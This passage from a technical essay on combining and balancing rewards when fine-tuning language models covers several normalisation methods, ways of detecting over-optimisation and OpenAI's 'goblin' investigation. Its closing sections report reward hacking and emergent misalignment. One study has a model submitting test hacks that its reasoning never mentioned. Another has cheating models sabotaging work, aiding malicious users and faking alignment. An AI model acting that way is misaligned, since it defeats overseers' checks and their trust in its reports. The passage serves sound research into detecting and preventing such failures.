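| Sum: quality + novelty − cost | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.3 | C |
| Product: quality × novelty × (1 − cost) | 0.072 | 0.378 | 0.360 | B |
| Gate: the sum if quality is at least 0.8, otherwise 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | A |

The scores are the same throughout, yet each rule makes a different reply the best.

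### What each rule gets wrong

A **weighted sum** lets a high score on one signal make up for a low score on another. When quality and cost have equal weight, quality minus cost is 0.3 for all three replies, so novelty alone decides the winner. If only the weight on quality changes, C wins below 1.5, B wins between 1.5 and 3.3, and A wins above 3.3. A gives the best advice, but a designer who tried only weights of 1 and 2 would never see it win.

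**Multiplying the scores**, as DARLING does with quality and variety, gives a high reward only if every score is reasonably high. A low score on a minor signal can therefore ruin the reward for a good reply. Reply A loses four-fifths of its reward because of its low novelty. Doubling any score doubles the reward, so raising novelty from 0.1 to 0.2 helps as much as raising quality from 0.4 to 0.8. Multiplying every quality score by 3 doesn't change how replies rank, so to make quality count for more, the designer has to raise it to a power greater than 1.

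Negative scores break a product altogether. A reply that scores −2 for quality and −3 for relevance gets +6, which beats the +2 of a reply that scores 1 and 2. If cost can exceed 1, then 1 − cost turns negative and lower quality *raises* the reward. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) offers a way around this for reward models, whose scores have no natural zero:

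$$u(x,y)=\log\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r_{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

Here $r_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference score for the prompt, and $\sigma$ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. Adding the logarithms of these numbers is equivalent to taking the logarithm of their product, so the total is high only if the reply is good on every property. With reference scores of zero, the bad reply above gets −5.2 and the better one −0.4. The transformation also limits how far one excellent score can compensate for a poor one, since raising a score from −1 to 0 adds 0.62 to the total and raising it from 4 to 5 adds only 0.01.

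**Gate.** A gate depends heavily on the judge's accuracy near the threshold. Ye and Benton's judge varied by about 5 points out of 100 when it scored the same story again. With that much noise, a reply that deserves 0.85 would fail a gate at 0.8 about one time in six. If no reply to a hard prompt passes, every reward is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Replies that pass need a minimum reward above zero, as with the length penalties.

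**Constraint.** A constraint limits the policy's average instead of each reply. Suppose the designer maximises novelty minus cost while requiring an average quality of at least 0.75. The best policy then writes A half the time and B the other half. Training can approach this policy by raising the weight on quality when average quality is below 0.75 and lowering it when the average is above. The weight should hover around 3.3, where A and B earn the same reward. The weakness is that excellent answers to easy questions can offset bad answers to hard ones in the average.

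**A different reward for each type of prompt.** Kim and Seo, for example, use different rewards for open and closed questions. A classifier could score the deposit question on quality alone, which favors A, or treat it as a brainstorming request and use the product, which favors B. A wrong label trains the model on the wrong reward. The classifier should read only the prompt, because otherwise the policy could write its reply to get the easier reward. Mixed requests like this one remain awkward. A sensible reward here would put a gate on the legal facts and add modest rewards for novelty and low cost only for replies that pass.

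### The signal with the largest spread dominates

The weights in a sum don't determine how much each signal matters. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so a signal can influence training only through its differences within the group. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, worked out the consequence. For uncorrelated rewards in a large group, and with weights included, the correlation between reward $i$ and the final advantage is

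$$\text{corr}(r_i,A)=\frac{w_i\,\sigma_i}{\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2\sigma_j^2}}$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of that reward. Suppose quality has a weight of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.1, while a length score has a weight of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlations are 0.23 for quality and 0.97 for length. The designer meant quality to count for more than twice as much, but length controls nearly everything.

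Ichihara and colleagues saw the effects of this when they trained models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. One reward, BLEURT, measured translation accuracy, and the other measured readability. Under GRPO, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. In one example, it returned a simplified English sentence and scored 0.99 for readability.

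To fix this, they divide each reward by its own standard deviation before adding the rewards up. The table gives the Llama model's results on new texts. In the last column, GPT-4o-mini compares the translations with those of the original model.

| Training | Accuracy | Readability | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50% |
| GRPO on the sum | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Dr. GRPO on the sum | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
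| Each reward normalised separately | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

Dr. GRPO doesn't solve the problem, because it also adds the rewards first. Normalising each reward separately lost almost all of the gain in readability, but the judge much preferred the result. Separate normalisation also came first with the other two models tested on Japanese, though GRPO on the summed rewards did less damage with those models.

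*Two is better than one* (2026) describes a slower failure with a small Qwen model. When the rewards were added at their original scales, accuracy peaked early in training and then gradually fell. Normalising each reward separately kept accuracy at its peak of 73.0% on school mathematics.

### What group normalisation erases

Adding two rewards before normalizing them loses information, even when they have the same scale. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two replies and two rewards that are each either 0 or 1. In one group the replies total 0 and 1, and in another they total 0 and 2 because the better reply earned both rewards. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is twice as large in the second group, so the advantages are the same in both groups.

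| Totals of the two replies | GRPO | GRPO without the division | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.5, +0.5 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1, +1 | −1.41, +1.41 |

GDPO, which Liu and colleagues developed at the chip maker NVIDIA, normalises each reward within the group and then takes the weighted sum:

$$A_i=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i}-\text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}$$

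GDPO first normalises each reward separately across the replies to a prompt, as *MO-GRPO* does, so a reward that is equal for all replies contributes zero. It then sums the normalised rewards and normalises the sums across the whole training batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger. Without the second normalisation, some runs failed to converge.

With equal weights, GDPO doesn't separate three replies whose first rewards are 1, 1 and 0 and whose second rewards are 0, 0 and 1, contrary to another claim in the paper. Each reply's second reward is one minus its first, so the two normalised values cancel and every advantage is zero.

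Liu and colleagues first tested GDPO on tool calling, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct format. Averaged over five runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct format with GDPO, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. GRPO without the division reached 29.3% accuracy but 0% correct format. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1, so some of GDPO's advantage may come from equalising the scales rather than from the finer distinctions in the table above.

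For mathematics, the second reward was a point for staying within 4,000 tokens. In a gated version, only correct replies could earn that point. The next table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model on AIME 2024.

| Training | Accuracy | Replies over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, plain length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, plain length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
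| GRPO, gated length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, gated length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the plain reward, both methods made the model less accurate than before training, though GDPO reduced accuracy less. Gating the length reward raised GRPO's accuracy by about as much as switching to GDPO did, but led to more long replies. Only GDPO with the gated reward beat the original model, by 2.3 points on a test of 30 problems. GRPO was slightly ahead on some of the easier mathematics tests, although Liu and colleagues say that GDPO consistently outperforms it. On programming tasks with three rewards, the two methods passed about the same share of tests, and GDPO's programs had fewer bugs.

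### What separate normalisation leaves unsolved

Normalising the scores doesn't determine how much each one should matter. If the three deposit scores are put through GDPO's formula with equal weights, quality and cost still cancel exactly, and C still ranks first.

Normalising each reward separately can also turn noise into a strong signal. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, point out that GDPO in effect gives a reward more weight on prompts where it varies little. The nearly identical novelty scores in the earlier example, from 0.499 to 0.501, would barely affect an ordinary sum with quality scores of 0.9 and 0.4. After separate normalisation, they count as much as quality does. This mainly affects continuous scores such as novelty and length, since a yes-or-no reward can't vary by a tiny amount. A designer can limit the problem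 by adding a constant to the standard deviation. With 0.05 added, the novelty advantages shrink from 1.41 to about 0.02.

Correlated rewards cause a different distortion, because whatever they share counts more than once. After normalisation, the covariance between reward $k$ and the weighted sum is

$$w_k+\sum_{j\neq k}w_j\,\rho_{jk}$$

where $\rho_{jk}$ is the correlation between two rewards. Suppose a judge's marks for clarity and completeness have a correlation of 0.8, novelty is unrelated to both, and all three have a weight of 1. The covariance is 1.8 for clarity, 1.8 for completeness and 1 for novelty.

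Olaleye and colleagues tried to remove the overlap between rewards mathematically before adding them. On tool calling with three or four rewards, their method earned about 4% more training reward than GDPO in all ten paired runs. Accuracy on new tasks was no better, and with four rewards it was 0.03 lower. The correction can also make a reward's effective weight negative, so that training pushes that reward down. With weights of 1 and 0.3, this happens to the second reward once the correlation passes 0.55. It happened in a mathematics run, where the format score fell from 0.67 to 0.13. *CorrGRPO* (2026) uses the correlations more cautiously, to rescale the final advantages, and claims that this is compatible with GDPO but not that it always improves on it. For now, it is safer to measure the correlations before training and merge rewards that nearly duplicate each other.

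### Weights from user satisfaction

Researchers met the problem of choosing weights long before language models. Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE* (1997), proposed deriving the weights from users' ratings of spoken dialogue systems, such as telephone timetables. They modelled performance as

$$\text{performance}=\alpha\,N(\kappa)-\sum_i w_i\,N(c_i)$$

where $\kappa$ measures task success, corrected for chance, and each $c_i$ is a cost such as the number of utterances or of repairs (utterances spent on correcting a misunderstanding). $N$ normalises each measure across all the conversations, so that seconds and utterances become comparable. The designer collects conversations, asks users how satisfied they were, and finds the weights with a linear regression of satisfaction on success and costs.

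Walker and colleagues illustrated the method with invented data for 16 users of two train-timetable systems. The regression gave weights of 0.40 for success and −0.78 for repairs, which together accounted for 92% of the variation in satisfaction. The number of utterances dropped out because it was highly correlated with repairs (0.91). System A succeeded more often than B, with an average $\kappa$ of 0.83 against 0.66, but it averaged 27 repairs per conversation against B's 10. The formula therefore ranked B higher, although the difference was not quite statistically significant. Because the data were invented, these weights don't show what users care about.

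*An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection* (2011) describes a later project that used real conversations. The researchers collected 219 conversations between 73 users and ELVIS, a system that read people their email aloud. They fitted a PARADISE formula to the data and used it as the reward for choosing between strategies, such as reading out the first message or only summarising what had arrived. Six more people tried the resulting policy, which is too few to establish much.

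*Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), a review, reports that researchers now use PARADISE much less because sophisticated chatbots are too complex for it. The regression is still an easy way to get starting weights, but it has the same problems as approval: if flattery raises satisfaction, signals that accompany flattery will get more weight. The regression can also make a signal look like a cause of dissatisfaction when it isn't. People with difficult problems may make more corrections and be less satisfied, even if the corrections themselves don't bother them. Comparing conversations about the same task removes part of that error. Walker and colleagues warned against reusing weights for another system or task without checking them again.

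### Trying several weights

Most designers run a sweep, training one policy for each setting of the weights and comparing the gold scores, as Meta did with three values for the weight on predicted hearts. The number of training runs multiplies with each added weight, so testing five values for each of two weights takes 25 runs.

Changing a reward's weight may not change the model's behaviour as expected. In a sweep on the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Liu and colleagues kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on the plain length reward from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Down to 0.5, the share of long replies on AIME changed by at most 1.3 percentage points, and not always upwards. The model clearly began to write longer replies only at 0.25. Staying short is much easier than solving the problem, so the model learned to earn the length reward first at almost any weight.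 With the gated length reward, lowering the weight steadily increased the share of long replies, as a designer would expect. It therefore makes sense to choose the rule for combining the rewards before spending compute on tuning their weights.

A designer can do part of the search without training, by scoring a few hundred stored groups of replies under each candidate weighting and having an expert look at the winners. The switches at 1.5 and 3.3, for instance, can be found from the deposit scores alone. But a designer can't use stored replies to see how the balance shifts once the policy has changed.

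### Holding each reward at its useful limit

The best weights also depend on how long training lasts, because each proxy has its own point of over-optimisation. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, tried to keep each reward from rising past that point. They trained GPT-2, a small and already old model, to write the next line of everyday conversations. One reward measured word overlap with the real next line, and the other measured whether the two lines had the same intent, such as asking or informing. The gold score averaged other automatic measures of wording and variety, so no people judged the replies.

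When training used either reward alone, the gold score rose and then fell. The reward's value at the peak is called its proxy point. Because the two rewards are correlated, a surface was fitted to the gold score as a function of both. Its highest point was not where the two separate peaks suggested, and using this joint point gave better results.

The most successful version of training keeps the policy as close as possible to the starting model while holding each reward at its target $\theta_i$:

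$$\max_\pi\;-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[r_i]=\theta_i \text{ for every } i$$

The weights adjust automatically. If a reward is below its target, its weight rises in proportion to the shortfall. If the reward exceeds its target, the weight falls and can become negative, so that training pushes the reward back down.

This method ended with a higher gold score than PPO with fixed weights, even though Moskovitz and colleagues used ten runs to choose the fixed weights, the same number they used to find the proxy points. It also held up better when training lasted three times as long. Setting the targets 10% too high or too low made the results worse, so the targets need to be fairly accurate. A version that searched for the targets within a single run saved much of the computation.

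Every version needs repeated gold scores during training, and once those scores guide the targets, they are no longer an independent check. The experiment covered only one task, two rewards and one small model. Setting a stopping point for each signal is still a useful idea for signals like novelty, for which the interview study described earlier found a normal range rather than a maximum to aim for.

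### Penalties that change during training

More recent methods also adjust the balance between rewards during training. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) reweights the rewards according to how far the policy has already mastered each one, and is equivalent to GDPO without this adjustment. *RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) recalculates the balance for every group of replies.

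They work on creative writing at the Chinese company Tencent, where a story has to be good and also obey instructions such as a word limit. A reward model scores the writing, and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model checks whether the text meets all the constraints. A fixed average of the two scores can still reinforce a beautifully written text that breaks the rules. RLMR subtracts a penalty $\delta$ from each text that breaks one, just large enough to put all of them below the group's average:

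$$\delta=\frac{n\,r_{\max}+n\gamma-\sum_i r_i}{n-k}$$

Here $n$ is the number of texts, $k$ the number that break a rule, $r_{\max}$ the highest writing score among those $k$, and $\gamma$ the required distance below the average. Suppose three texts score 9, 8 and 2, and the second is too long. With $\gamma$ at 1, the penalty is $(24+3-19)/2=4$. The scores become 9, 4 and 2, with a mean of 5, so training reinforces only the first text.

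A plain gate would also put the second score below average, by setting it to zero. Unlike the gate, RLMR still ranks the well-written text that breaks a rule above the poor one that follows the rules. But if seven of eight texts score 8 and break a rule, and the eighth scores 1 and follows them all, the penalty grows to 15 and training strongly reinforces the bad text. Liao and colleagues discard groups in which every text fails or all the scores are very low, but that doesn't cover this case.

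The table compares rewards for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The writing column shows how often a judge model preferred the model's text to the answer that experts had chosen as the best from six leading models. The other columns show scores on instruction-following tests.

| Reward | Writing | ComplexBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 3.9% | 74.8% | 83.4% |
| Writing score only | 8.0% | 68.4% | 80.4% |
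| Constraint check only | 1.2% | 83.9% | 82.8% |
| Average of the two | 6.4% | 73.9% | 84.0% |
| RLMR | 11.6% | 79.0% | 86.7% |

Training on the writing score alone also pushed the average length above 1,400 tokens, which makes it hard to keep to a word limit. RLMR beat the fixed average on writing with all four models tested, and on following instructions with three of them. The fourth, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, did slightly worse on ComplexBench. Discarding uninformative groups explains some of the gain, but RLMR still scored 9.3% for writing without that step. Liao and colleagues didn't compare RLMR with a plain gate, so they haven't shown that recalculating the penalty helps.

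RLMR did less well in the human evaluation than its abstract suggests. The abstract of the version published in March 2026 reports a 72.75% win rate in expert comparisons. In the full results, where ties were allowed, RLMR won 45.5% of comparisons against training on the writing score alone and 33.5% against the fixed average. Counting every other comparison as half a win turns 45.5% into exactly 72.75%, but this would be fair only if all of those comparisons were ties.

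## Detecting over-optimisation during training and after release

However a designer combines the signals, enough training can still lead to over-optimisation.

### The shape of the decline

In 2022 Gao and colleagues fitted curves to the rise and fall of the gold score. They measured how far the policy had moved by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and counted the starting model's gold score as zero. The gold score followed one curve for best-of-$n$ sampling and another for reinforcement learning:

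$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the benefit wears off. Both depend on the reward model and must be fitted separately for each method.

For best-of-$n$ sampling, the distance depends only on $n$, because the KL divergence is $\log n-(n-1)/n$. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.3, the curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta\approx1.67$, a divergence of 2.78, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 43 replies.

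| Replies to choose from | $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.80 |
| 43 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

The curve is flat near its peak, so choosing from 16 replies instead of 43 loses very little. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, then confirmed that it held up to $n=60{,}000$, which is good evidence that it applies beyond the data used to choose it.

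The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. With the same invented coefficients, the peak is at $d=10.3$, a KL divergence of 106. The peak depends exponentially on $\alpha/\beta$, so a small error in $\beta$ moves it a lot. Raising $\beta$ from 0.3 to 0.35 lowers the divergence at the peak from 106 to 41. A designer who fits the curve to the first part of a run therefore shouldn't rely on the predicted peak. The formula also can't be right at the very start, where its slope is infinite.

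A KL limit doesn't carry over between reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence for the same gain, partly because it can change the policy in ways that affect neither the proxy score nor the gold score. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score.

Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the policy could train against them for longer before its gold score peaked. With the same reward model, a 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, and its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. Gao and colleagues tested only those two policy sizes.

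Well-behaved noise in the reward model would slow the rise in true reward but not reverse it, so Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal form of Goodhart's law.

### Later tests of the curves

DPO and similar methods have no separate reward model to exploit, but they still over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold score and found that the reinforcement learning curve fitted them well. A quadratic in $d$, the best-of-$n$ shape, fitted about equally well. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between win rate and divergence but didn't stop win rates from declining, and may have made the decline worse.

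Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped, without finding a clean formula for how much. Aouad and colleagues derived one in 2026. They assume that the true quality of replies follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A policy that has moved by a KL divergence of $K$, guided by $M$ comparisons, can then improve on the starting model by at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

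where $p$ is the share of all possible replies that would suit a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, the data can't support further gains, and moving further only risks over-optimisation. Ten times as many comparisons raise the useful limit on $K$ by only about 2.3.

The experiments varied $M$ from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest reward model, the peak gain closely followed the square root of $\log M$ ($R^2=0.992$), but plain $\log M$ fitted nearly as well (0.990), while $\sqrt M$ fitted much worse (0.803). Larger reward models supported the predicted formula more clearly. Under either logarithmic formula, extra data brings rapidly diminishing returns. But nobody knows $p$ for a real product, so we can't use the formula to set an actual KL limit. Aouad and colleagues also used best-of-$n$ and reweighted stored replies instead of training a policy.

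### When the correlation breaks

Designers usually choose a proxy because it correlates with quality in ordinary behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds on this by defining reward hacking only for proxies that correlate with the true reward in the starting policy's behaviour. Hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy breaks the correlation and leaves the true reward lower than it was under the starting policy.

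One example is a traffic simulator with a few self-driving cars among human drivers. Under normal driving, a higher average speed goes with shorter journeys. Self-driving cars trained to raise average speed blocked the slip roads, which sped up traffic on the motorway but kept the drivers behind them from joining it.

A model can be over-optimised without meeting this definition of hacking. In the best-of-$n$ example above, the gold score starts to fall at $n=43$ but doesn't drop below the starting model's until about $n=180{,}000$. A designer who waited for hacking in this sense would already have lost all the benefit of training.

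The definition leads to a guarantee. If the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of $r$ under the starting policy, then

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Each $\Delta$ is a gain over the starting policy, each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation under that policy, and $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far the policy has moved. If $r$ is 0.6 and the proxy has risen by 0.9 standard deviations at a $\chi^2$ of 1, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.17 standard deviations. If the proxy gain then reaches 1.2 standard deviations at a $\chi^2$ of 4, the bound falls to −0.67 and no longer guarantees that the true reward has risen.

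The guarantee is weak for weak proxies. The proxy cannot gain more than $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ standard deviations. At a correlation of 0.27, which Landesberg measured among replies to the same prompt, the proxy's gain would have to exceed 96% of that maximum before the bound rose above zero.

Laidlaw and colleagues propose penalising $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ instead of the KL divergence, because it rises much more when training makes a rare reply common. Suppose training turns a one-in-a-thousand reply into 10% of the output. The KL divergence is 0.37 and $\chi^2$ is 9.8. Raising a common reply from 10% to 43% gives the same KL divergence, but a $\chi^2$ of only 1.2. The penalty therefore discourages rare exploits, but it discourages rare excellent replies equally, which matters to anyone who wants to reward novelty.

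The chat experiment used a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The starting model scored 16.37 on the true reward. Training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16, while training with a KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and with a chi-squared penalty to 16.94. The difference between the two penalties is too small to show which is better, since the KL result varied by 0.27 between runs, though the chi-squared result varied by only 0.07. The researchers set each penalty to the strength that worked best, which they could identify only because they knew the true reward. The main results also don't include an unpenalised run stopped at its peak. Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty acts like early stopping suggests that such a run might have done about as well.

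The second part of the remedy is to measure how far the policy diverges from the starting model in which situations it ends up in, as well as in the choices it makes in each one. The two measures are the same for a single reply, but they can differ over a long conversation, because a slight change in every turn may lead to situations the starting model never reached. In the simulators for traffic, blood glucose and pandemics, the best penalty on divergence in situations beat the best penalty on divergence in choices, but nobody has yet shown this for conversations.

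### What to watch during a run

The proxy's own curve looks healthy throughout over-optimisation, so the designer has to log other figures next to it.

| Figure | Symptom | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score on held-out prompts | Falls while the proxy rises | Over-optimisation |
| Reply length | Climbs with no gain in gold score, or drops as needed steps disappear | The reward favours padding, or the price per token is too high |
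| Repeated phrases | One word or opening becomes several times as common | A reward favours a verbal habit |
| Share of replies that ask a question | Jumps, or falls by half | Questions avoid a penalty, or the reward favours closing the conversation |
| Farewells | Appear in the middle of conversations, like the "bye" replies at Meta | The reward favours friendly endings |
| Refusals | Rise on questions the model could answer, or vanish where it should refuse | A refusal is the cheapest safe reply, or users' disapproval counts against it |
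| Diversity | Ten replies to one prompt contain fewer different answers | The policy has settled on one high-scoring pattern |
| Results by type of use | One type gets worse while the average improves | A signal that suits some requests spoils others |

A program can compute most of these measures at every checkpoint. It should use the same prompts each time so that changes in what users ask don't affect the figures.

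The gold score is expensive to measure because detecting a small fall can take marked replies to hundreds of prompts. Suppose the adviser marks replies to the same prompts at two checkpoints, and the change in mark varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 2. With 100 prompts, the average change has a standard error of 0.2, so a fall of 0.3 could easily be chance. With 400 prompts, the standard error is 0.1, and the same fall is hard to dismiss as chance.

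An average score can hide a serious fault. If factual questions make up 60% of requests and improve by 0.3, while personal advice makes up 10% and gets worse by 1.5, the overall score rises by 0.03, assuming the other requests don't change. Splitting the results by type means marking more responses, because each type needs enough prompts of its own.

For reasoning models, a designer can also search the hidden reasoning for signs of cheating. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) used a simple list of hacking-related terms to do this during training on coding tasks. The search can miss many hacks. With a stronger KL penalty, the paper's 32-billion-parameter Olmo model more often reasoned as if trying to solve the problem, then submitted a hack that its reasoning hadn't mentioned.

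### Stopping, lowering a weight or replacing a signal

When the gold score falls, the first step is to return to the checkpoint where it was highest. If the designer changes the reward without going back, the policy keeps the behaviour it has already learned. It is best to set a stopping rule before the run starts, such as stopping after two successive falls larger than the standard error. The designer should also rescore the chosen checkpoint on fresh prompts, because the highest of many noisy scores is probably an overestimate.

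Some evidence favours stopping training early over using a stronger penalty. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used a detector of reward hacking to decide when to stop training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The resulting model did better than one trained with a KL penalty, which also restricts useful changes. *EvalStop* (2026) proposes stopping runs automatically when their scores on separate tests decline. In simulation, 98% of the runs it stopped were over-optimising, and it wrongly stopped 1.5% of healthy runs. A rule that stopped every run at the same point ended far too many healthy ones.

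The 98% depends on how common bad runs are. If only 20 runs in 1,000 were bad and the detector caught all of them, it would also stop about 15 healthy ones, so only 58% of its alarms would be correct. Someone should therefore read replies from a flagged run before the company discards it.

To choose between lowering a weight and adding a new signal, the designer must look at each signal separately. They can sample several replies per prompt from the current policy, have the adviser mark them, and repeat the within-prompt correlation test from before training. Here are some invented results for the deposit model.

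| Signal | Correlation at the start | Correlation now | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model's quality score | 0.5 | 0.4 | Keep |
| Novelty | 0.3 | 0.1 | Lower the weight |
| Brevity | 0.3 | −0.4 | Remove or replace |

Any positive weight on brevity now favours worse responses, because there is no padding left to cut. Novelty still helps slightly, so its weight only needs to be reduced. A negative correlation with quality is a good reason to act, although Ye and Benton found that a positive one doesn't prove a signal is safe.

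If the failing signal is a reward model, the designer can train a new one on the policy's latest replies. Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing the same total distance into $k$ stages, each with a fresh reward model, adds $\beta d\log k$ to the gold score, assuming each new model is as good as the last and the distances add up. With $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0.3$ and $d=10.3$, one replacement halfway would raise the gold score from 3.1 to 5.2. This is probably optimistic, because over-optimisation soon returned after Ye and Benton updated their score-only reward model.

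### OpenAI's goblin investigation

Some faults never lower the scores that a company monitors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced one such fault, a model's habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. The habit was mostly harmless, and the account is unusually candid about how a reward can shape a model in ways nobody intended.

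The first clue came from users, who complained after GPT-5.1 launched that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began to check for verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" in a few responses asked OpenAI to include it. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. Both words were still rare enough that nobody was alarmed.

Mentions of the creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked at where they occurred. ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, including a playful one called "Nerdy". Nerdy produced 2.5% of all replies but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so goblins came up about 78 times as often per reply with Nerdy as without it. Nerdy's instructions asked for playful language, which explained part of the difference, but not why the mentions were increasing from one model to the next.

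The next step was to find the reward responsible. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. For each reward $k$, the comparison amounts to

$$\text{uplift}_k=\text{mean over tasks}\,\big[\,\bar r_k(\text{with the word})-\bar r_k(\text{without it})\,\big]$$

As in the earlier agreement tests, comparing responses to the same task removes differences between tasks, since playful tasks might produce both more mentions of goblins and higher scores. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It gave higher scores to responses with the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, compared with the roughly half expected if the words made no difference to the score.

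OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets or the size of the uplift. The comparison also can't show whether the reward favoured the word itself, since replies with goblins may have been more playful in other ways. A designer could test that by replacing "goblin" with a plain noun and scoring the reply again. Either explanation would account for the spread, because training also makes a word more common when the reward favours something that comes with it.

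The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet goblins also appeared without them. OpenAI tracked both cases over training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion. For instance, if mentions had tripled from 2% to 6% of Nerdy replies, they might also have tripled from 0.02% to 0.06% of other replies. OpenAI concludes that the behaviour spread from Nerdy replies to the others. That is the most likely explanation, but another reward that applied in both cases could produce the same pattern. Training a copy of the model without the Nerdy reward would have shown which explanation was right, but OpenAI reports no such run.

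Reused data probably spread the habit further. Developers often use replies that a model wrote during reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins, as well as unusually frequent mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. A later model can therefore learn the habit from the data even if nobody rewards it any more.

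OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins and similar creatures, and filtered training data that contained them. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It launched without the Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. As a stopgap, OpenAI told the model in Codex not to mention such creatures. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which made an exception where a creature was "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

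The investigation depended on someone noticing the right word. To find habits that nobody has noticed, a designer can have the old and new models answer the same prompts, count every word and short phrase in the answers, and rank them by how much their frequency has changed. The company should run the same search on any data it plans to reuse. A habit in the training data can outlast the model that introduced it, so rolling back the model, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update, may not remove the habit.

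### Whether small hacks lead to worse conduct

A model that says "goblin" too often is only irritating, but some researchers worry that learning to exploit rewards can also make a model behave badly in unrelated situations, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned models on conversations in which the assistant exploits a crude scoring rule. A typical example is a haiku that repeats "tree" because the scorer counts nature words. According to Yudelson and Ivanov's summary in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the models went on to exploit scoring rules in new and more serious tasks, and some, but not all, also misbehaved in other ways. This study is the closest to chat rewards because many of its examples had nothing to do with computers. But the models copied written examples of hacking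 instead of discovering hacks through a reward.

A November 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues used reinforcement learning on coding tasks from the company's real training. Yudelson and Ivanov report that models that learned to cheat on the tests also sabotaged work, cooperated with malicious users and faked agreement with their developers' aims. Three measures prevented the wider misconduct: stopping the cheating, training on varied safety examples, and telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this setting, which is called "inoculation prompting". The idea behind inoculation prompting is that a model with permission to cheat doesn't learn to think of itself as a cheat.

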